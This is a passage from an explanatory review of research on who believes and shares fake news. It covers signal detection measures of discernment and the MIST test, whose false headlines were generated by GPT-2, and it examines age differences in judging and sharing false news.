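# Age, education and media literacy as predictors of who believes fake news, and whether the findings hold for text written by language models

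## What counts as falling for fake news, and how it is measured

Fake news is false or misleading content made to look like news reporting. It may be an invented story under a newspaper-style headline, or a real photograph captioned as if it came from a different war. Research on who believes it grew quickly after 2016, the year of the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election as US president. In *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2023) reviewed experiments that showed people misinformation about the real world, and found three from 2016 and 312 from 2021.

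Much of this research compares older readers with younger ones, graduates with people who left school early, and people with more media literacy with those who have less. Media literacy means the knowledge and skills to understand and evaluate media messages. Schools, libraries and social media companies want to know whom to help, but the published findings conflict. Most of these findings are based on false news written by people. It is unclear whether they also hold for false news written by language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write new text, including news-like articles.

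Part of the conflict comes from differing definitions. Lazer, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *The science of fake news*, defined fake news as fabricated information that has the form of news but not the organisation or intent behind it. By this definition, the outlet matters as much as the story, because a fake-news outlet lacks the editorial checks a newsroom uses to try to get things right. Experimenters seldom apply such a definition directly. They usually use stories that fact-checkers have judged false, or make up false headlines themselves. Some studies go beyond outright fabrication. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), for example, tested people on news posts that presented material out of context.

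### Four outcomes

"Falling for" fake news can mean at least four things. Exposure is encountering false news, for example by visiting a site that publishes it, and researchers can measure it from browsing records, without a survey. Belief is judging a false item to be true. Discernment is the ability to tell true news from false, separate from any general tendency to believe or doubt, so measuring it requires showing people both kinds of news. Sharing is passing an item on, whether or not one believes it.

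The same person can seem resistant to fake news when a study measures exposure or belief, but vulnerable when it measures discernment or sharing. Suppose a reader, Marta, gets her news from a regional paper and never visits sites that publish fake news, so her browsing record shows no exposure. In an experiment, she believes only two of ten false headlines, which looks like good resistance. But she also believes only three of ten true headlines, so her discernment is poor. She rejects most of the false headlines because she doubts nearly everything. Afterwards, she forwards two headlines she had correctly called false to her family's group chat because she thinks her brother will find them funny.

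People sometimes share news they don't believe. The review *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) cites research in which people purposely shared headlines they had identified as false, and gives the figure as 16%. Differences between groups can also depend on which outcome is measured. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, note that in earlier studies older adults visited more low-quality news sites and shared more misinformation than younger adults, yet generally judged the truth of news as well or better.

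Researchers have studied some of the four outcomes much more than others. Of the 759 studies that Murphy and colleagues examined, 78% measured belief in the misinformation, 18% measured intention to share it, and five studies recorded actual sharing. Fewer than half showed participants both true and false information, and only 52 studies, about 7%, reported a measure of discernment. Most of those 52 date from 2020 or later. In the older literature, "susceptibility" is therefore likely to mean belief in false items, with no true items for comparison.

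### The headline task

Most of the evidence on discernment comes from the headline task, an experiment in which people judge true and false news headlines one at a time.

Researchers first collect true and false headlines. According to Sultan and colleagues, the false ones come mainly from fact-checking organisations such as Snopes and the true ones largely from mainstream outlets. Other teams write their own false headlines. Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* that headlines taken from circulation are closer to what people meet in daily life, but participants may remember them or react to the political camp they belong to. Invented headlines reduce those problems but are somewhat less realistic. In either case it helps to test the headlines on a separate group first, as Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) recommend in *A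 Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*. Such a pretest can show, for instance, whether a headline favours Democrats or Republicans.

Participants then see each headline, sometimes with a picture, a byline or the name of the source. They say whether it is accurate, real or trustworthy, either by answering yes or no or by using a six- or seven-point scale. Nearly all studies use equal numbers of true and false headlines, although people read far more true news than false. Participants who expect half the items to be false may well be more suspicious than they are when reading news in everyday life. Researchers studying judgement also have to avoid interference from other questions, so Sultan and colleagues excluded data from participants who were asked both whether the headlines were true and whether they would share them.

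Studies differ most in how they score responses. The crudest score is the average belief in the false headlines. A better one subtracts the average rating of false items from the average rating of true items. In *Closing the Motivation Gap*, which used this difference score, participants rated each post on four five-point questions (whether it was credible, was accurate, reflected reality, and contained falsehoods, with the last one reversed). The researchers measured discernment by subtracting the average rating of the out-of-context posts from that of the accurate posts.

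Tests with few items also give noisy scores. The first wave of that study used four posts, two of each kind. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants saw four true and two false items, so a person's score on the false ones could only be 0, 50 or 100%. One poorly chosen headline can change such a score by 50 percentage points. Averages over many people are still reasonably reliable, but having so few items adds a lot of noise to estimates of how scores vary with age or schooling.

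*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. On average, participants could tell true news from false, rating true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also somewhat better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations, so their mistakes tended towards excessive doubt. A score based only on false headlines would miss mistaken doubt about true news.

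### Separating discernment from response bias

Response bias is a tendency to call news true (a true-news bias) or false (a false-news bias) regardless of whether it is true. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure response bias and discernment separately. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, explains how to apply the theory to headlines.

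Signal detection theory assumes that every headline gives the reader some impression of how true it is. These impressions form a bell curve for true headlines and another, with a lower average, for false ones. The curves overlap, so some false headlines seem truer than some true ones. The reader sets a threshold and says "true" to any headline that seems truer than that. Discernment is the distance between the two averages, and response bias is the position of the threshold.

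Researchers cannot see the curves, but they can work back to them from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of true headlines that the reader calls true. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of false headlines that the reader calls true. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The formulas are then:

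d′ = z(H) − z(FA) for discernment, and

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2 for response bias.

Suppose reader A rates 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones as true, while reader B rates 60% of true headlines and 20% of false ones as true.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines called true (hit rate) | 80% | 60% |
| False headlines called true (false-alarm rate) | 40% | 20% |
| False headlines correctly called false | 60% | 80% |
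| z(hit rate) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.25 | −0.84 |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | 0.29 |

A and B are equally good at telling true news from false, and differ only in that A leans towards "true" and B towards "false". A study that used only false headlines would find that B caught 80% of them and A only 60%, and would wrongly rank B as more discerning. The ranking would flip if the study used only true headlines. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* treats susceptibility as a matter of false alarms, meaning false headlines judged true. A has twice as many as B, but a high false-alarm rate can come from either poor discernment or a readiness to say "true", and the rate alone doesn't show which.

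The sign of the bias score means different things in different papers. In the textbook version, which Batailler and colleagues use, a higher c means that the reader is less likely to call news true, so A's score is negative. Sultan and colleagues use positive values for a lean towards "true", so A would score positive and B negative. The study of cyber hygiene treated false news as the signal that participants had to detect, so its c of −0.23 indicates a tendency to say "false". The same number from Batailler and colleagues would indicate a tendency to say "true". The terms "true-news bias" and "false-news bias" are less likely to be misread than the signs.

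A perfect score makes d′ infinite, so researchers adjust proportions of 0 and 100% before calculating it. With ten headlines of each kind, one common adjustment turns these into 5% and 95%, which caps d′ at about 3.3. The usual formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Finally, d′ can disagree with the simpler difference score. Readers A and B both have a gap of 40 percentage points between their hits and false alarms. A third reader who called 95% of true headlines and 55% of false headlines true would have the same gap, but a d′ of 1.52. Two studies can therefore rank the same people differently even if both use true and false headlines and call the result discernment.

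In real evaluations, a bias toward calling headlines false can look like discernment, the ability to tell true from false. Maertens and colleagues tested 421 American players of *Bad News*, an online game that teaches the tricks of misinformation, before and after they played. After the game, players correctly judged an average of 0.28 more of the four false headlines but 0.17 fewer of the four true ones. Their total score changed little, and the change was not statistically significant. A test with only false headlines would have made the game look successful. Researchers still dispute how general this pattern is. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes an earlier re-analysis in which the game, in all but two cases, made players more inclined to say "false" without improving their discernment. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* covered 33 experiments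 on similar games and videos, with 37,025 participants, and found better discernment with no added bias.

A single threshold is a simplification, since people may apply a lower one to news that suits them. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, therefore separate sensitivity to truth, the overall threshold, and myside bias, which is the tendency to accept information that fits one's own views. This matters when comparing groups, because if the headlines happen to favor the politics of one age group, that group's answers will partly reflect the choice of headlines.

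### A standard test with machine-written headlines

For years, research teams each chose their own headlines, so it was unclear whether their tests measured the same ability. Maertens and colleagues built the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST) to give them a common measure. The full version has 20 headlines, ten real and ten fake. People mark each as real or fake, and their score is the number they get right.

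The false headlines came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The University of Cambridge's public announcement, *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*, calls it "ChatGPT version 2", but GPT-2 is much older and weaker than ChatGPT. The researchers gave the model examples from five existing questionnaires on conspiracy beliefs, empty but profound-sounding statements and deceptive headlines, then removed duplicates and irrelevant headlines from the thousands it generated. They took the real headlines from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated as least biased and very high on factual reporting, including Reuters, the Associated Press and the Pew Research Center.

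This gave 413 headlines. Four misinformation experts from different countries sorted them into real and fake, and the researchers kept the 289 that at least three experts classified correctly. A further review by three people cut the set to 100. Next, 409 Americans sorted those 100 headlines, and the researchers used their answers to find the headlines that best separated strong performers from weak ones while covering a range of difficulty. The final false headlines include "Certain Vaccines Are Loaded with Dangerous Chemicals and Toxins", and the real ones include a report that Hyatt would remove small bottles from its hotel bathrooms.

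The resulting test is decent but imperfect. Scores correlated at 0.58 with those on an existing test of COVID-19 headlines, which suggests that the two tests measure related but not identical abilities. When participants retook the test after eight to nine months, their two scores also correlated at 0.58, so individual scores are not very stable. The median American scored 14 out of 20 and the median Briton 13. Readers A and B would both be expected to score 14, A by getting eight real and six false headlines right and B by getting six real and eight false ones right. Because the total doesn't show their opposite biases, Maertens and colleagues recommend that researchers also report the scores for real and false headlines, along with separate measures of distrust and naivety.

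GPT-2 made up the test's false headlines, and experts agreed that they looked fake, but they do not come from published stories that fact-checkers had refuted. Some are so vague that it is hard to see how anyone could refute them, such as the claim that government officials have manipulated stock prices to hide scandals. The expert filter also removed GPT-2's most convincing headlines, which limits what the test can show about machine-written news in general.

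Comparisons by age and education depend on whether the headlines work the same way in each group. For the 20-item version, the researchers report that no headline worked differently by gender or political ideology. They did check age and education for an alternative 16-item version and found no significant differences. But they compared people above and below the median in a sample with an average age of 33, so the check provides little evidence about people in their seventies.

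### Whether wording and answer scales change the result

Even when studies use the same headlines, some ask participants how accurate a headline is, while others ask how reliable or manipulative it is. If those questions measured different things, it would make little sense to pool the answers. Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. They gave the 20 MIST headlines to 2,622 Americans, whom they randomly assigned to one of eight conditions. The conditions combined five wordings (accurate, manipulative, reliable, trustworthy, real or fake) with three types of answer (a choice between two options, a six-point scale and a seven-point scale). The study included only the combinations in common use.

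Average scores were similar in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, a choice between "real" and "fake", participants scored higher on discernment and on recognising real headlines, but not on spotting false ones. The scoring method may explain part of this difference. The researchers gave each answer between 0 and 1 point depending on how close it was to the correct end of the scale, so someone who leaned cautiously in the right direction would earn partial credit on a seven-point scale but full credit in a two-way choice. This cannot be the full explanation, because it should also have raised the scores for false headlines.

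Results were more mixed on a stricter test, which checked whether responses to the headlines were related in the same pattern in every condition. This is the minimum for treating two versions of a test as equivalent. The 20-item MIST failed across both wordings and answer scales. The eight-item short form passed across wordings. Across answer scales, it also met a tougher standard, which required each headline to be as closely related to the underlying ability on one scale as on another. Roozenbeek and colleagues conclude that the variations are minor and that studies with different wordings can be compared. This seems right to us for average scores, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the question does not matter. The study also used the same headlines throughout, and different headlines may well cause larger differences than different questions.

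### What "controlling for" other traits means

In an invented example, graduates judge 72% of headlines correctly and other people 66%. Graduates also tend to score higher on analytical thinking, the tendency to check a first intuition. Researchers usually measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? Many people say first, but the correct answer is second.

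A regression that controls for analytical thinking estimates the gap in judging news between graduates and non-graduates who have the same score on a test of analytical thinking. That gap might be one percentage point, even if the gap between all graduates and all non-graduates is six. Both numbers can be correct because they measure different comparisons. The smaller gap doesn't show that education has no effect, because education may have helped make the graduates analytical. If so, the regression has subtracted part of the effect the researcher was looking for.

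In Roozenbeek and colleagues' data, scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test had a modest correlation of 0.15 with discernment on the MIST. The researchers then added skill with numbers, political ideology and actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to look for reasons why one might be wrong) to the regression. Cognitive Reflection Test scores no longer predicted discernment to a statistically significant degree, except in the condition where people chose simply between real and fake. Whether a trait predicts discernment therefore depends on which other traits are in the regression, and in this case it may also have depended on the answer format.

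Maertens and colleagues worried that people might do well on the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST) simply because they follow the news. But controlling for news consumption barely changed how well the MIST predicted performance on a separate test of manipulative posts. In a sample of 2,220 Americans, the coefficient fell from 0.366 to 0.362.

Sultan and colleagues adjusted their pooled estimates, so each one describes the effect of a trait with the other traits in the model held at their averages. Their estimate for education compares people with different amounts of schooling but the same age, gender, politics and analytical thinking score. An unadjusted comparison of graduates with everyone else could give a different result.

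## Age and judging whether news is true

In experiments that ask people to judge news, people in their fifties and sixties usually tell true news from false as well as people in their twenties, and often better. These results mostly contradict older people's reputation for being easy to fool online. But the older group's advantage is modest, and some large studies do not find it. Much less is known about people over 70.

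### The pooled American experiments

The strongest evidence that older readers judge news more accurately is the meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues. It pooled the raw answers from 31 experiments, a total of 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people, whereas most meta-analyses average published results. All the experiments took place in the US and used the headline task with both true and false headlines. Participants were 18 to 88 years old, with an average age of 41.

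The researchers had the raw answers, so they could calculate discernment and response bias the same way for every experiment, even where the original report gave only the share of correct answers. They fitted one model to all the data. It allowed some headlines to be more believable than others and some people to be better judges, and it let the effect of age vary between experiments. It also included gender, education, party, analytical thinking and whether a headline suited the reader's politics. The researchers had predicted that older people would show better discernment.

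The results supported the prediction. The estimate for age was 0.38, with a 95% credible interval (the range that very probably contains the true value) of 0.29 to 0.47. Older people also had a stronger tendency to call headlines false, with an estimate of 0.19.

Sultan and colleagues divided age by two standard deviations, about 31 years in their data, so the 0.38 is roughly the difference in discernment between a 26-year-old and a 57-year-old. Average discernment was 1.19, and the model's predictions are about 1.00 for the 26-year-old and 1.38 for the 57-year-old. If neither had any response bias, they would judge about 69% and 75% of headlines correctly, a difference of about one headline in 20.

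Real readers have a response bias, and including the estimates for it shows where older readers do better. The percentages below are calculated from the published estimates.

| | Age 26 | Age 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment (d′) | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Response bias (positive means leaning towards "true") | 0.07 | −0.13 |
| True headlines called true | 71% | 71% |
| False headlines called false | 67% | 79% |

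On true headlines, the 57-year-old's extra doubt cancels out the benefit of better discernment. On false headlines, doubt and discernment work in the same direction. The whole difference between the two readers is therefore in the false headlines, where it is 12 percentage points. A study that showed people only false headlines would find an age gap about twice as large as a study that used both kinds. (The percentages describe a typical reader and a typical headline, and run a little high. Actual accuracy across all the experiments was 68%, while a discernment of 1.19 implies 72%.)

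The age difference is about as large as the difference between the parties, where Democrats scored 0.42 higher than Republicans. It is smaller than the difference for analytical thinking, which was 0.66 across two standard deviations.

"Older" in this analysis mostly means middle-aged and above. Sultan and colleagues split participants into three age groups for their charts, and the oldest group started at age 48, according to the Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?*. The model also fits a single straight line across all ages, so if discernment rose until 65 and then fell, the line would not show the fall.

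### Volunteers who took the test online

A much larger study points the same way. *Profiling misinformation susceptibility*, by Kyrychenko, Koo and colleagues, analysed Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST) results from more than 66,000 people in 24 countries (PANGEA Lab, *"Hot Paper" Spotlight*, 2025). Dolan (2025) reports in *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds* that the researchers put the test on a public website and promoted it through press releases and social media. Between June 2023 and July 2024, they received over 114,000 submissions from people who agreed to share their data. They analysed the 66,242 that were for the 20-headline version and from countries with at least 250 submissions.

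ASIS International's *Who is Most Susceptible to False or Misleading News?* reports that Generation Z, whom the researchers defined as people born from 1997 to 2012, did worst at judging whether news is true, averaging 16.42 out of 20. Millennials averaged 17.58, Generation X 17.86 and baby boomers 17.84.

Boomers scored 1.42 headlines, or seven percentage points, higher than Generation Z, close to the gap Sultan and colleagues' model implies between ages 26 and 57. But most of the difference is between Generation Z and millennials, and the three older generations are within 0.3 points of each other. This looks more like a weakness among the youngest than steady improvement through adult life.

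The volunteers also did far better on the test than most people. When Maertens and colleagues gave the same test to Americans, the median score was 14, while here even the lowest-scoring generation averaged over 16. People who follow a link to a misinformation test are likely to be interested in misinformation. The older generations averaged close to 18, which left little room for differences between them to show. Far more volunteers called themselves liberal to some degree (52,082) than conservative (4,491).

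Generation Z volunteers were less confident in their performance than older volunteers, and Dolan reports that their confidence tracked their scores more closely.

### From age 11 to adulthood

People get better at telling true news from false during adolescence. In *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection*, Lemaire, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested 432 French pupils aged 11 to 14 and 132 adults with an average age of 27. Everyone rated 56 headlines, half of them true, on a four-point scale from "not accurate at all" to "very accurate". The false ones came from fact-checking websites, and the researchers chose topics that teenagers would know.

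The 11-year-olds rated true and false headlines almost the same. From age 12, pupils rated the true ones reliably higher, and the gap widened with age. Adults were still better than 14-year-olds at telling true headlines from false ones, by 0.40 standard deviations, a moderate difference.

Better reasoning seems to be part of the cause. The participants also answered two trick questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Their scores statistically accounted for 29% of the link between age and discernment, 70% of the link between age and ratings of false headlines, and none of the link between age and ratings of true ones. Lemaire and colleagues suggest that recognising true news may depend more on general knowledge or media literacy. Two questions are a crude test of reasoning, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The pattern still makes sense, because readers can often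 reject an absurd story by thinking about it but can rarely confirm a surprising one by thinking alone.

### Knowledge and interest in politics

One of the best studies of American adults found no age difference in discernment, the gap between people's accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines. *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news* (Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler, 2024) used three surveys from 2018 with 9,944 respondents, whom the polling company YouGov had selected and weighted to resemble the US population. Respondents rated political headlines from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). People aged 60 and over rated both false and mainstream headlines 0.16 points lower than people aged 18 to 29 did, so the two groups' discernment was practically identical, with a margin of error of about 0.07 points.

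Because of a programming error, everyone in two of the three surveys read tips on spotting false news before rating the headlines. The tips probably didn't remove an age difference in discernment. In the third survey, a random half of respondents saw no tips, and the age difference among them was also not statistically significant.

The more likely reason for the null result is that the researchers controlled for how closely people followed public affairs and how many questions they could answer on a short political quiz, such as how long a US senator's term is. Older respondents scored higher on both measures. Sultan and colleagues' model included neither.

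The same surveys produce a different result without these controls. Respondents rated headlines again about two weeks later, and *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* (Lyons, 2023) analyses those second ratings. Its *Full results appendix* shows that people aged 60 and over rated false headlines 0.16 points lower than the youngest group did, but mainstream headlines only 0.03 points lower, so their discernment was about 0.13 points higher. With the controls, the difference in the second ratings was −0.01. The two analyses also weighted respondents differently, so the controls probably explain most of the change but may not explain all of it.

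This supports the idea that older readers do better because they know more and follow the news more closely. Sultan gave a similar explanation, citing political knowledge and general experience, in an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding How We Interpret and Share Misinformation*. The evidence cannot separate knowledge from interest, since people learn about politics by following it, and what they learn makes it easier to follow. The evidence also comes from political headlines, and knowing how the Senate works may not help a reader judge a false story about vaccines.

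A 65-year-old and a 25-year-old who follow politics equally closely would probably judge these headlines about equally well. But most 25-year-olds follow politics less closely, and young people do worse in the comparison without controls. That comparison is the relevant one for a library deciding which age group needs help.

### Slanted news

Older people do better than younger people at judging plainly false stories, but they did worse on the hyperpartisan headlines that Lyons and colleagues also tested. These headlines came from heavily slanted outlets, but fact-checkers had not found them false. One claimed that George Soros's money was behind a group supporting a Democratic candidate in Florida. The gap between older people's ratings of mainstream and hyperpartisan headlines was 0.17 points smaller than the youngest group's, even with knowledge and interest held constant.

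Partisanship seems to be the main reason. Respondents of all ages gave higher ratings to headlines that favoured their party, but the difference was largest among the oldest. Hyperpartisan headlines were rated 0.48 points higher by people aged 18 to 29 when they favoured the respondent's side, and 0.86 points higher by people aged 60 and over. For false headlines, the increases were 0.48 and 0.63 points respectively.

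Ramos and Van Boven (2026), in *The age of misinformation*, studied 697 people in Brazil and 1,716 in the US around the 2022 elections. They found that age did not reliably predict how well people could tell true news from false, but older people's accuracy judgements favoured their own political side more strongly. Differences in income and education did not explain this stronger bias.

It is debatable whether believing a hyperpartisan headline is a mistake. Lyons describes such headlines as technically factual but misleading, so someone who rates one "somewhat accurate" may be judging the facts correctly but missing the slant. Still, much of the poor-quality news that circulates is hyperpartisan, so tests that use only fabricated stories will tend to make older readers look less easily misled than they are.

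### Caution

Older readers' apparent advantage may partly reflect a tendency to doubt all news, true or false. *One Dose Is Not Enough* (Craig and Vijaykumar, 2023) tested 231 people aged 18 to 35 and 237 people aged 55 and over in the UK on ten false statements about COVID-19, such as that garlic can cure it. The younger group rated the statements as more truthful throughout the experiment. None of the statements were true, so older participants may have been better informed or may simply have doubted more. The groups also differed in gender, with only 43 men in the younger group and 112 in the older.

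*Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* reports two experiments in which older adults were more doubtful of headlines than younger adults, but not clearly better at telling real headlines from fake ones. In the first experiment, younger adults gave real headlines an average accuracy rating of 3.81 and fake ones 3.54, while older adults gave them 3.47 and 3.11. The difference between the age groups did not depend reliably on whether the headlines were real.

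Caution cannot fully explain why older people are better at telling true news from false. Sultan and colleagues estimated response bias separately and still found better discernment among older people. Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023), in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, also found better discernment among older adults, who were no more inclined than younger ones to answer "false".

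### Reasoning and memory

Analytical thinking does not seem to fully explain why older people show better discernment. Sultan and colleagues held it constant and still found a clear age difference. Analytical thinking improves discernment, and in a talk that the Harvard Gazette (2026) reported, Lyons said that it increases with age. But he also said that it matters less for older people's discernment than for younger people's, because older adults rely more on what they already know.

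Memory should put older readers at a disadvantage in judging whether news is true. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A repeated claim is easier to take in, and readers mistake that ease for a sign of truth. If ageing makes it harder to recall where a claim came from, older people may rely more on how familiar it feels.

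Lyons tested this with the two rounds of ratings in the YouGov surveys. In the first round, respondents saw a random half of the 16 headlines. In the second, they rated all 16, so he could compare headlines they had seen once with headlines new to them.

| Average rating in the second round (1 to 4) | Ages 18–29 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines, new | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| False headlines, seen before | 2.09 | 1.98 |
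| Mainstream headlines, new | 2.66 | 2.60 |
| Mainstream headlines, seen before | 2.72 | 2.72 |

One earlier viewing raised belief in false headlines by 0.15 points in the oldest group and by 0.05 in the youngest. Even so, the oldest group rated previously seen false headlines lower than the youngest group did. It also remained better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, with a gap of 0.74 points between its ratings of the two, compared with 0.63 for the youngest group. But Lyons tested only a single repetition. A viral story might appear in someone's feed many times, and the effect could build up.

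Other experiments give less reason to think that repetition affects older people more. In *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, participants saw some fake headlines once and others three times. The extra viewings raised younger adults' ratings by 0.18 points and older adults' by 0.12 in the first experiment, and by 0.12 and 0.08 in the second. Lemaire and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between 11-year-olds and adults in their twenties. Whether older people are more affected is therefore still uncertain. Lyons has by far the largest sample, but he did not plan the age comparison in advance.

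If having seen a headline before affects older people more, most headline experiments would not detect it. Sultan and colleagues left out studies that deliberately showed people headlines beforehand, so their result mainly describes how people judge a headline the first time a study shows it to them.

### People over 70

Many studies of "older" readers include very few old people. *Breaking (Fake) News* found that older participants were better at telling true news from false, but only 1.3% of its sample was aged 65 to 78, and almost half was between 20 and 40. The result is therefore some evidence about 45-year-olds but almost none about 75-year-olds.

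*Aging in an "Infodemic"* (Pehlivanoglu, Lighthall and colleagues, 2022) compared young adults, most of them around 20, with people aged 61 to 87. According to UPI (2022), participants read 12 full-length news articles, some real and some fake, between May and October 2020. The researchers randomly assigned people to read articles about COVID-19 or other subjects. The young and older groups were about equally accurate, and both found fake news about COVID-19 harder to detect.

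Problems appeared only among participants over about 70. Even in that group, the effect of age on accuracy depended on people's analytical reasoning, their mood and how often they followed the news, according to the University of Central Florida's *New JEP*. Some people in their late seventies may therefore judge news as well as they ever did, while others struggle. This was one study, and the finding comes from a subgroup of a sample that was not large. It is a good reason to study very old readers separately, but not yet firm evidence of a decline.

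### Whether older people in online studies are unusual

Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who take part in online studies probably have better digital skills than others their age. A 75-year-old who answers surveys on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, is probably less typical of her age group than a 25-year-old who does the same. If researchers are comparing ordinary young people with exceptional old people, the difference they find between age groups may come from how they recruited participants.

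Recruitment can matter this much. In the pooled experiments, participants from Mechanical Turk scored 0.60 higher on discernment than participants from Lucid, another survey recruitment service. That is more than the 0.38 difference across 31 years of age. If the older participants were unusually skilled by a similar margin and the younger ones were not, recruitment alone could produce the entire result.

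There are reasons to doubt that it does. The 0.38 is the difference between people of about 26 and 57, and most Americans of 57 are online, so the 57-year-olds in these studies are probably not very unusual. The task also requires little digital skill, since participants only read a headline and choose an answer. In the YouGov surveys, which matched respondents to the US population on demographic and political traits, older people still did better before the researchers controlled for knowledge and interest.

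However, YouGov's respondents had also chosen to join an online panel, and matching them on age or party does not make their internet skills typical. This selection probably exaggerates the advantage of people in their fifties and sixties somewhat without hiding a large weakness, but it could well hide one among people over 75. Researchers could check by drawing a sample from home addresses and giving people who are not online a paper version of the test.

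Leaving out older people who never use the internet does no harm for some purposes. They rarely see online fake news, and someone designing a warning label for a social media site mainly needs to know about the people who use that site.

### Growing older or being born earlier

A difference between age groups can come from ageing itself or from when people were born (a cohort effect). If people born in 1958 judged news well when they were 65, it may be because they had had 65 years to learn about the world, or because they grew up with newspapers and a few television channels. In a study carried out in a single year, no statistical control can separate the two effects, because a person's age determines their year of birth.

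Kyrychenko and colleagues report their results by generation, but the results can't separate the effect of generation from the effect of age, because everyone in Generation Z was 27 or younger when they took the test and everyone else was older. Generation Z's low scores may come from being young, in which case they should score about as well as today's millennials by 2040. If the cause is growing up with social media, the gap should remain.

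Combining studies from different years does not solve the problem, because the year of the test can also affect scores. People may have become more suspicious as fake news received more attention. Any two of age, year of birth and year of testing determine the third, so researchers can separate their effects only by assuming something about one of them, for example that the year of testing made no difference.

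Lyons and colleagues say that their results do not distinguish ageing from cohort effects. They suggest that people over 60 may be too trusting because they grew up with a few, mostly reliable news outlets. Their data don't fit this explanation well, since older respondents trusted mainstream headlines less than younger ones did.

The clearest evidence that age itself has an effect comes from the French pupils. The 11- and 14-year-olds differed noticeably in discernment, although they were born only about three years apart, too close together for a large difference between generations. This doesn't show whether people keep improving between 26 and 57.

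For now, the finding that older adults judge news better applies to people born roughly between the 1930s and the 1970s, and it may not apply to people who reach the same ages in 2050. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly over decades and add new people of each age in every round. They would also need fresh headlines of equal difficulty each time, because old news becomes either familiar or forgotten.

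## Age and sharing false news

In most experiments, older people judge headlines at least as well as younger people do. Yet older Americans share more false news on social media and visit more of the websites that publish it. The evidence on sharing and visits comes from records of online activity, so it does not depend on people's memory or honesty. It mostly concerns US politics, and much of it dates from the 2016 and 2020 elections.

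### Facebook in 2016

In *Less than you think*, Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) compared Americans' survey answers with the links they had posted on Facebook. YouGov surveyed 3,500 people during the 2016 presidential campaign, and 2,711 of them said they used Facebook. After the election, YouGov asked respondents for temporary access to their profiles, and the researchers matched 1,191 profiles to survey answers. The data included links people had posted on their own timelines, but not their News Feeds or posts they had already deleted.

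To identify fake news, the researchers started with a list of sites that BuzzFeed News journalists had found publishing invented election stories. They removed Breitbart and any other site that a classifier had labelled as hard news. This left 21 sites, most of them pro-Trump, and the researchers counted every article from these sites as fake news.

Only 8.5% of the sample (101 people) posted any articles from the 21 sites, and 63 of them posted exactly one. Thirteen people posted five or more, including one who posted 50. These counts imply that those 13 people, about 1% of the sample, posted at least 49% of all the fake news links.

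Older people were more likely to share fake news. Guess and Nagler's *Who Was Most Likely to Share Fake News in 2016?* (Washington Post, 2019) reports that 11.3% of people over 65 shared at least one link from a fake news site, compared with 3% of people aged 18 to 29. People over 65 shared an average of 0.75 articles, and people aged 45 to 65 shared 0.26.

Age groups also differ in politics, schooling and how much they post, so Guess and colleagues fitted a model that held these traits constant. Its coefficient for being over 65, compared with being 18 to 29, was 1.900. The model uses the logarithm of the number of articles shared, so this means people over 65 shared e^1.900, or about 6.7, times as many false news articles as otherwise similar people aged 18 to 29, which is the source of the widely quoted "seven times".

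The estimate is very uncertain. The coefficient of 1.900 has a standard error of 0.750, so its 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 3.37 (1.900 ± 1.96 × 0.750). Converted to ratios, this means people over 65 may have shared anywhere from 1.5 to 29 times as many articles as the youngest group. The interval is so wide because very few people shared any, especially in the youngest group, which is the baseline for every ratio.

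Guess and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second list of sites. These were the sources of false campaign stories, debunked by fact-checkers, that the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow had collected. The ratio for people over 65 fell to 3.2, or 4.0 without the control for how many links people posted. The table shows ratios and 95% intervals calculated from the published coefficients, with that control included.

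| Articles shared, compared with ages 18–29 | BuzzFeed News list | Allcott and Gentzkow list |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 30–44 | 2.1 (0.4 to 9.9) | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.4) |
| Ages 45–65 | 2.9 (0.7 to 12.7) | 1.6 (0.9 to 3.1) |
| Over 65 | 6.7 (1.5 to 29) | 3.2 (1.6 to 6.1) |

A group whose interval includes 1 may not differ from the youngest group. Only the over-65s clearly differ from it. "Three to seven times as many" is a fairer summary than "seven times", but it still leaves out most of the uncertainty.

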